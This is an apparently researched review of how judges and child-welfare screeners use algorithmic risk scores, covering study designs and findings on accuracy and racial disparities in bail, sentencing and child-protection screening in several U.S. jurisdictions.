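Many tools change their recommendation at a fixed score. People just above and just below that score should be nearly alike, even in the information that only the judge sees. A sudden change in decisions at that point must therefore come from the recommendation. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

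Researchers can compare the size of this change between groups. If release rates fell by 20 percentage points for Black defendants and 10 for white defendants, judges would be following harsh advice more readily for Black defendants. Prejudice could explain this, but judges might also have more information beyond the score about white defendants and so rely less on the score for them. The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody adjusts scores to move people across it. Its results apply only to people near the cut-off, and a scale with few levels makes the comparison rougher.

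### Randomized access to a tool

A court can also show the judge the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a trial can reveal and applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The following example uses invented numbers, with 1,000 cases in each half of the trial.

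| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 |
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 80 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 600 | 570 |

Randomization should give each half about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released 30 fewer of them, so he must have wrongly detained 30 more. He also released 20 fewer people who reoffended, so the score led to 10 more errors overall. This calculation works even though the total number of wrongful detentions in each half is unknown. Repeating it for each race would show whether the score widened or narrowed the racial gap in wrongful detentions as a share of all cases. It would not show how large the gap was without the score, so this kind of trial cannot measure the judge's own bias.

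The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told a defendant his score and that changed his behavior. The method also assumes that seeing a score in one case does not influence the judge's later decisions in cases without one. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible. They judge each decision only by what the defendant would do if released, without considering whether a harsher decision would have prevented it.

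The trial cannot say exactly how the algorithm would do on its own, because nobody observes the people whom the judge detained and the algorithm would have released. D’Amour shows that, in the simplest case, the range of possible differences in error between the algorithm and the judge has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(the judge detains and the algorithm would release),

where ℓ is the cost of a wrongful detention relative to a wrongful release. In Dane County, of all the cases that judges decided without the score, 9.4% were ones where the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended release without payment. If both errors cost the same, the range is almost 19 percentage points wide. Combining both halves of the trial can narrow it. Researchers have also randomized access to a risk score in child protection.

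### Accidents that show workers a wrong score

A fault can create a test that no agency would run on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a glitch showed child-welfare screeners some wrong scores. Researchers can later work out the correct scores and compare cases that had the same displayed score. Suppose screeners saw a high score on 200 reports, and it was correct for 100 of them and much too high for the other 100. If they screened in 70 of the first group and 50 of the second, they must have used something other than the displayed score to recognize that the second group was less serious.

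This shows that the screeners did not just follow the machine, and a comparison by race can show whether they caught errors equally often for each group. The screeners did not necessarily have side information, because they may have read the same records that the model used. The design assumes that they did not know about the fault and that the affected cases did not differ from the others except in what the correct score captures.

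### Measuring the effect of deferral

In a deferral system, the model's own answer is often available for comparison. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a drug in a medical trial and ask how it changes the accuracy of the answer. The system gives each case a score for how much better the human is likely to do, and defers the case if the score reaches a threshold. For a deferred case, the effect is

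τ = 1{the expert is right} − 1{the model is right},

where each term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. So τ is 1 if the expert corrects the model's mistake, −1 if the expert replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

An auditor who knows the model's predictions on the deferred cases can calculate τ for each case and average it over all of them or over one group. In the earlier worked example, the expert made 30 errors on group A's 200 deferred cases where the model would have made 60, an average effect of 15 percentage points. On group B's 400 deferred cases, the expert made 112 errors where the model would have made 120, an average effect of 2 points. Multiplying each effect by the group's deferral rate gives the gain in the group's overall accuracy, which is 3 points for A and 0.8 for B. An auditor who knows only the deferral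 rate and the overall accuracy of the model and the system can find the average effect by dividing the gain in accuracy by the deferral rate.

Palomba and colleagues calculated these effects by sex for chest X-rays that might show an airspace opacity. When the system deferred about 20% of cases, the human readers improved accuracy on men's deferred X-rays by 26 points. The effects for women were positive but smaller, and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral helped men and not women is too strong, because the test set had only about 880 X-rays and they tested the effects for men and women separately but not the difference between them.

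When the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, perhaps because a company will not share them with an outside auditor, only the effect of deferral near the threshold can be estimated. This is done by comparing the expert's accuracy on cases just above the threshold with the model's accuracy on cases just below it. The same limit applies when a hospital gives some of its doctors' work to a model, since nobody records what the doctors would have said about the model's cases. If the expert does better at the threshold, the system should probably defer more, but this is weak evidence about cases far from the threshold. Even the local effect is hard to measure with small test sets, and most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates of it on real data were not statistically significant.

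The comparison assumes that if the expert decided the cases on both sides of the threshold, the expert's accuracy would not jump there, and that the same is true of the model. This assumption fails if the expert tries harder after learning that the model deferred. Auditors can check whether unusually many cases fall just above the threshold, whether the patients on either side differ in age or sex, and whether similar jumps appear at arbitrary points elsewhere. These checks can expose a problem, but passing them does not prove that the assumption holds.

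Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one case does not affect the expert's accuracy on another. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that it can, because people's accuracy changed with the mix of cases they saw. An effect measured at one deferral rate may therefore not hold at another.

The framework also assumes that the correct answers are known. In the galaxy data that Palomba and colleagues used, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of 30 annotators, and the expert is one of those annotators chosen at random, so a mistake that most annotators make counts as correct. In a bail system, the correct answer is missing whenever the judge detains someone the model would have released, so there is no record of which one was right.

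## Do judges who use risk scores add racial bias?

The answer depends on whether judges' decisions are compared with the decisions they would have made by always following the score, or with the decisions they made before they had it. Suppose a judge was harsher on Black defendants before she had the score and is exactly as harsh afterwards. Her decisions are more biased than the score's advice, but the score did not make her more biased.

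In Kentucky, a racial gap in bail decisions opened when the state began to recommend leniency, and it was wider than the recommendations alone would have produced. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score, but introducing the score did not measurably change the racial gap in sentences across the state. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, but about a tenth of judges made more accurate ones.

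### An experiment with crowdworkers

The most controlled evidence on how a score changes people's judgements of Black and white defendants comes from online workers, not judges. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment with 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read short profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so Green and Chen knew what each one had done after release, and they paid workers more for accurate estimates.

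Every profile gave the defendant's age, offence, criminal record, race and sex. For 304 of the workers, it also gave the prediction of a model that used neither race nor sex. The other 250 workers judged defendants from the same pool of 500 without it. Green and Chen could therefore measure how far the score moved people's estimates for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score itself. If people put a defendant's risk at 30% unaided, the score is 40%, and people who see the score settle on 36%, its influence is 0.6.

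When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate of a defendant's risk, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so participants were more willing to raise their estimates for Black defendants.

A higher score raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This small difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). It was significant when Green and Chen counted every estimate separately, but that test is less cautious because many of the estimates concern the same defendant.

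Green and Chen also looked at how often people who saw the score departed from it.

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Race did not predict these departures once the analysis accounted for age, charge and criminal record. Participants tended to raise their estimates for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the model had already counted. Black defendants had more of these on average, so a participant with no hostility towards them could still produce much of this gap by counting a criminal record twice. However, race did help predict how much a high score raised participants' estimates, even after similar adjustments.

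The score still made people more accurate. If an estimate of at least 50% counts as a prediction of misconduct, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the model alone. For each race, the score closed about 39% of the gap between people's false positive rate and the model's. But people who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Some of this racial difference came from the model, which also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

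An experiment like this can show that a score that ignores race may have unequal effects once a person interprets it, but not how large the effect is among judges or whether it exists among them at all. Judges have more experience, and experts are generally less willing to take advice. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. This should reduce a score's influence in court. But a judge may see a defendant's face and name, which could make race more salient than a word in a written profile would. The participants also worked for about 20 minutes, and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail. They didn't have to worry about being blamed for a release, which seems to matter a good deal to real judges.

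### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky's 2011 bail law required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months (The Intercept, 2020). More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge granted the recommended release to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

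Green and Chen summarize Stevenson's study as finding no effect on racial disparities, which is true within courts. But Stevenson also found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient than other judges after the law, which can widen the gap across the state even if no court's own gap changes.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined the same law more closely. Kentucky judges usually decided bail within minutes, over the phone. A pretrial officer described the case and could give the defendant's risk level, which came from 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A score below 14 meant low or moderate risk, which covered about 90% of cases. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail in these cases, and it made no recommendation for the rest. A judge could override the recommendation by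 giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The law changed the advice judges received but not how officers calculated the score, which created a natural experiment. Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail after June 2011 for people below the cut-off, and subtracted the change for people above it, about whom judges received no new advice. The recommendation raised the rate at which judges waived money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 15 points.

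Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants received it about 10 percentage points more often, and the gap also appeared between people with identical scores. Among high-risk defendants, there was no consistent racial gap before or after. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail after the law. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high scores.

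Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. If judges in nearly all-white counties start waiving bail and judges in mixed counties carry on as before, the statewide gap grows even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

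This does not rule out prejudice. A judge may resist leniency because many local defendants are Black, but be equally strict with white defendants in the same court, so a comparison within that court would show no racial disparity. But mixed counties differ from white ones in other ways, and the link between the racial makeup of a judge's caseload and the judge's response was no longer statistically significant when Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

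The racial result is also less certain than the finding that recommendations matter. It comes from the March 2024 version of the working paper. A newer version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), leaves race out of the abstract and conclusion, and lowers the estimated increase in lenient bail for cases near the cut-off from 50% to between 30% and 40%. Leaving race out does not retract the racial result, which fits Stevenson's earlier finding about which judges became more lenient, although both studies concern the same law.

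### Cover for mistakes

Many Kentucky judges already knew defendants' risk levels before 2011, so a recommendation that only repeated them should have changed little. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. The mistake is public when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can tell when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. If the recommendation was to release, she can point out that she followed the state's advice. Albright said in an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

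Albright sets this out in a simple model. A judge waives money bail if

Pr(misconduct) × cost of blame ≤ Pr(detention) × cost of detention,

where the left side is what the judge expects to suffer from leniency and the right side is what she expects to suffer from setting money bail. The probability of detention is the chance that the defendant can't pay. Suppose this chance is 50%, detention costs the judge 1 unit, and blame for a bad release costs 5. She will waive bail if the risk of misconduct is at most 10%. If a recommendation halves the cost of blame to 2.5, she will accept a risk of up to 20%. Her estimate of the defendant's risk has not changed.

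Most of the effect appears to come from the recommendation, although the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have been hearing for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points, even though a judge learns almost nothing from being told that such a person is low risk.

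These results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey information. They are weaker evidence that it worked by protecting judges from blame, since judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature's wishes. The evidence is weakest for the explanation Albright suggests for the racial gap, which is that judges in racially mixed counties may expect less protection from the same recommendation, perhaps because the public there scrutinizes leniency more closely. That would fit the pattern, but the study did not measure how much protection judges thought they had.

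Judges can also use risk scores to justify severity. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who selectively cited the scores in pretrial hearings to support punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones will be harsher overall than one who follows every score. In Kentucky, where the average score was 6.4 for Black defendants and 5.3 for white defendants, such a judge would have more opportunities to justify severity towards Black defendants, even without considering race.

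### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

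Overall incarceration for these offences did not fall, because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. A separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions also found that recommendations helped low-risk people avoid incarceration and that racial bias persisted, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*.

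In the online appendix to their published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) looked at which defendants received longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score. The percentages below are calculated from their regression results for 2003 and 2004. Each row adds an adjustment to those above it, and every row accounts for sex, marital status and employment.

| Adjusted for | Sentences of Black defendants | Sentences of young defendants |
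|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Sentence recommended by the state's guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Which judge decided the case | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| A second risk score that uses race | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The last row shows a test of whether judges were responding to a real difference in risk that the official score missed. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model, which used more facts about each case and included race as a predictor. If Black defendants had received longer sentences because they were more likely to reoffend than their official scores implied, adjusting for the new model's score should have reduced the gap, but it did not. However, the new score was not much better at predicting reoffending than the official one, and judges may have known things about the offences that neither score included.

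Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before Virginia adopted the tool, so the gap in the table doesn't measure the tool's effect. Stevenson and Doleac compared how the racial gap changed for offences the tool covered and for those it didn't. They found no evidence that the gap grew statewide, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in sentence lengths for Black defendants.

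The racial gap grew in the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so relying on the scores hurt them more. Judges were also more likely to be lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Whether overriding the advice widens or narrows a racial gap can depend on the rule that produces the recommendations. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the advice in every case might have slightly widened the gap in Virginia, although this result was not robust. In Kentucky, it would have narrowed the gap from 9.3 points to 3.3. One likely reason is that Kentucky recommended leniency for about 90% of defendants, which left little room for the advice to differ by race.

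The tool had a clearer effect on age disparities. It raised the probability of incarceration for young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by 12%. If judges had fully complied with the tool, these increases would have been 15 points and 53%. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending and counts heavily in the score. But judges often treated it as a reason for leniency, and their overrides prevented most of the increase in punishment that full compliance would have caused.

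Evidence from Virginia also gives some support to the idea that scores protect judges from blame. The state used a separate tool for sex offenders, and only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores. Average sentences fell anyway, because judges became more lenient towards those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if the person reoffended. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. The scores may instead have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had believed, but the tool only ranked offenders and did not estimate anyone's chance of reoffending.

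### Judges who did better than the algorithm

None of these results show whether the overrides were mistakes. In a study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues tested this for bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city that adopted a pretrial risk tool earlier than most American courts. The law there directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

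The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how often detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 75% of defendants, and 18% of those released misbehave. If only 16% would have misbehaved had the judge released the 75% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's discretion has raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points without releasing more people.

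On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% were more accurate than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues report that these judges were also fairer.

The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, and included both strict and lenient judges, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and the defendants whose recommendations they overrode looked similar on paper to those the other judges chose.

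The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate judges' release decisions using only the recorded facts. The better judges were more accurate than their imitations, so the other information they considered must have helped. The other judges were less accurate than their imitations, which suggests that the additional information mostly made their decisions worse.

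Several of the weaker judges' habits help to explain this. They gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to strong ones. They relied more on money bail, under which release can depend on a defendant's money rather than the danger they pose, whereas the better judges more often required counselling or addiction treatment. The weaker judges also overreacted when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people, without any detectable improvement in accuracy. This effect was concentrated among defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for such crimes.

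This last habit could reflect stereotyping or fear of blame. Albright points out that judges might become stricter after a publicized crime because another mistake would now have worse consequences for them.

The most direct evidence about race comes from a survey in which the judges ranked what mattered to them when setting money bail. The weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. This suggests that attention to race is one reason some overrides are worse, but it isn't proof, because judges may misreport their reasons, and those who consider race may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect their accuracy.

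The 90% figure is not the share of judges who are racially biased, because a judge whose overrides are random can harm Black and white defendants equally. The main results were also similar when the researchers analyzed defendants by race, so poor decisions about one racial group do not explain the judges' poor average.

### The case for judicial discretion

Judges can reply that predicting misconduct is only part of their job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also consider deterrence and retribution, and a sentence is supposed to reflect how blameworthy a person is. A 19-year-old may be more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still deserve a shorter sentence for the same crime. If so, a researcher who counts every lenient sentence for a high-risk teenager as an error will overstate how often judges err.

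The Virginia data support this defence on age. Judges were consistently lenient to the young, as is traditional in sentencing. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and find that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that trade would be good is a moral question that a more accurate score would not settle.

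The same defence is much weaker for the racial gap. Mercy towards the young cannot explain why Black defendants in the table received longer sentences, because the comparison already adjusts for youth. No accepted purpose of sentencing justifies a longer sentence because of race. Judges might be responding to unrecorded facts, such as how much harm a particular theft caused. Those facts could explain the whole gap only if they were worse for Black defendants on average, even among people with the same risk score and recommended sentence.

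Judges have less room to appeal to other aims in bail decisions, because the law limits them to considering the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac still expect many judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers before trial. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked at defendants by age and by the severity of the charge, so leniency towards the young is unlikely to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, which avoids the problem of biased arrest records. The study could not rule out every other motive. If a judge released a risky defendant so that the defendant could care for his children, the decision would still count as a mistake.

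Judges may also have good reason to doubt a particular score. Given one Virginia defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the state's tool gives the reoffender a higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's model, which used more information, reached only 59%. A judge who gives such a score little weight loses little information. But Green and Chen's participants could not tell when their tool was more or less accurate, and the more confident they were, the worse they did. If judges are similar, they may distrust an accurate score as readily as an inaccurate one.

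In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have larger effects. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, it would probably reduce misconduct without detaining more people, but it would also remove the discretion of the judges who were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. To restrict only the other judges, a court would have to measure each judge's results, because age, politics and experience would not identify them.

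## Do child-welfare screeners widen or narrow racial gaps?

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour calls a child-protection hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the agency must decide whether to investigate the family (a screen-in) or not (a screen-out). American agencies handle about four million of these calls a year, according to *Better Together?*, and don't have enough investigators to visit every family. A mistaken screen-out can leave a child in danger, while a mistaken screen-in brings an official into a family's home needlessly and can eventually lead to a child being placed in foster care.

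Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since 2016. If the county had investigated every child with a high score and nobody else, it would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, a gap of 18 percentage points. When screeners used the score to help them decide, the gap was 7 points, down from 8 before they had it. They avoided the much larger gap that the score alone would have produced, but narrowed the existing gap only slightly.

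### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Workers in Allegheny County can look up hundreds of facts about a family in county records, including earlier reports of maltreatment, criminal cases and mental health treatment. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the report was screened out. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if the report was screened in. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

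A caseworker gathered information and recommended a decision, then ran the tool and passed the report to a supervisor, who decided. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, but the county could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The two models predict second reports and foster placements rather than abuse itself. A second report may come from a spiteful relative, and a foster placement may reflect officials' bias. Critics also object that the tool draws on records that mostly concern poor people. The first version counted a family's use of public assistance, which a wealthier family would rarely have on file. The county dropped this from the second version in 2018.

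The designers of a similar tool in Colorado built it to predict foster placement because placement is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records. *Better Together?* checked that tool against hospital records its designers had not used. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across the main racial and ethnic groups. The score therefore helps predict harm, at least in that county, but this does not show that a Black child and a white child with the same score are in equal danger.

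Most of the research below measures the racial gap in screen-in rates. Such a gap may be justified if children in one group are in danger more often, and an investigation can also connect a family with useful services. None of the Allegheny figures can show how large a justified gap would be.

### Workers who saw the wrong score

The glitch that showed Allegheny's screeners some wrong scores lasted more than a year after the launch. It made some database queries return zeros, so a parent with a long record could look like one with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones.

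Workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the children in the group whose scores were too low and for 15% of the rest. Workers were also less likely to follow a mandatory flag when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

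Workers could still look up the correct history in the county's records, and they had heard the call. A longer paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that the facts of the case partly predicted which scores were wrong. Reports with underestimated scores may have described more serious allegations, in which case workers would have screened in more of them whatever the tool displayed. The study is good evidence that workers used other information, but weaker evidence that they could detect the tool's mistakes.

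The longer analysis also makes the result for wrong flags look less certain. It included only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. Workers seemed more likely to screen these in than similar reports without one, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. If the tool did lead workers to open needless investigations, it probably did so through the flag, which made screening a report out more trouble than screening it in.

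After the tool arrived, workers screened in more of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag (77%, up from 65%) and fewer of the others (49%, down from 61%). The racial gap stayed at 9 points, although this shift could have widened it because Black children had higher scores on average. Workers screened in 68% of reports involving a Black child and 59% of other reports before the tool, and 62% and 53% afterwards. One possible reason the gap didn't widen is that, in the 2020 analysis, the increase for the highest-risk reports was slightly larger for white children than for Black children.

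### A hypothetical gap and an actual one

Cheng and Stapleton's paper originally reported that workers had reduced the racial gap from 20 points to 9. In April 2022 county staff told the researchers that the data contained errors, including a faulty identifier for individual children, and supplied a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected screen-in rates are below.

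| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread, because the "algorithmic decisions" in which workers reduced the disparity were hypothetical. A Black family in Allegheny was about as likely to face an investigation after the county introduced the tool as before. Logan Stapleton told reporters in an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

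The hypothetical rule in the last row also screens in more children than the workers did. It screens in every child with a score of 15 or more, which is 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for the workers (both calculated from the published counts). The comparison by Fogliato and colleagues is fairer because it limits the tool to screening in as many reports as the workers did. The tool alone would then have screened in 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of others. Its 15-point gap is still wider than the workers' 9-point gap, but by 6 points rather than about 11.

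Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers narrowed the tool's gap by going easier on Black families with high scores. Workers responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race. At a given score, they were more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child, both before and after the tool was introduced.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 68% of Black children and 50% of white children have high scores. Workers investigate 55% of high-scoring white children and 35% of low-scoring ones. For Black children, both rates are 4 percentage points higher, at 59% and 39%. Overall, workers investigate 52.6% of Black children and 45% of white children. This 7.6-point gap is less than half the 18-point gap that would result from following the tool alone and investigating only the high-scoring children. Workers narrow the gap, despite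 being harsher towards Black children at every score, because they follow the score only loosely and most of the racial difference lies in the score; ignoring the score and choosing children at random would remove the gap altogether.

A gap narrower than the tool's is therefore not enough to show that workers judged well, and the interviews are better evidence. Cheng and colleagues watched screeners at work and found that the screeners considered each report as a whole and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post about the research, describes a worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old convictions are more common in the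 files of Black families, discounting them would narrow the gap even if the worker never thought about race.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were correct for 46.5%. After the correction, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair, because it scores workers on the outcomes the tool predicts, while workers are often trying to judge something else, such as whether a child is safe now. The racial gap in accuracy barely changed. In the corrected data, it was about 14 percentage points for the tool and 6 for the workers.

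### Did the tool reduce the actual gap?

In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about Allegheny's tool, finding that it reduced racial disparities in screening decisions, case openings and removals of children from their homes. A version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026.

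Like Albright in Kentucky, they compared the change in one group with the change in another, a method called difference-in-differences. They also used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison to remove trends unrelated to the policy. Both designs estimate what the gap would have been without the tool. If it would have widened, a gap that stayed at 7 or 8 points would count as a reduction. The result can therefore be consistent with the raw figures, but it depends on whether the comparison groups accurately show what would have happened without the tool. It may also matter that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, though this is a reason to examine the method closely, not to dismiss the finding.

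Cheng and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation, commissioned by the county, also found a smaller racial gap in screen-in rates after the launch, but possibly a larger racial gap in accuracy. The Allegheny studies give little reason to think that the tool widened the gap in screen-in rates, but whether they show that it narrowed the gap depends on the method.

Screeners' effect on racial gaps could change as the workforce changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that many of the screeners they studied had learned the job without a score, and wondered whether later recruits would be as independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced Allegheny workers followed the scores more closely, and that this pattern did not differ by the child's race. But the scores alone would produce a wider racial gap than the workers' decisions do, so if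 all workers followed them more closely, the gap in decisions would probably grow even without any prejudice among the workers.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score helps children comes from a randomized trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial from November 2020 to March 2022 and describe it in *Better Together?* (revised February 2026). When a report came in about a family in the treatment group, the screening team could look up a score predicting whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. The team could not see scores for families in the control group.

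Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree on a decision. They could ignore the score without penalty, but their notes show they looked it up at least 73% of the time. The model used neither race nor the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training included examples in which the allegation should outweigh the score. A child with a score of 1 still needs an investigation if the caller describes sexual abuse.

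Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, so their measure did not rely on the agency's own decisions. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, a change just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

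When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom teams left alone later had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits. Teams screened in about 30% of children with or without the tool, and a child's score had almost no relationship to the decision in either group. Teams therefore seem to have chosen better for reasons other than investigating more families or more high-scoring children.

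Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let workers concentrate on what had changed instead of piecing together a family's history. The teams' notes offer some support for this, since notes written with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty. But the trial did not test the explanation directly, and any prompt to consider a family's history might have helped as much as the score did.

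### Few Black children in the trial

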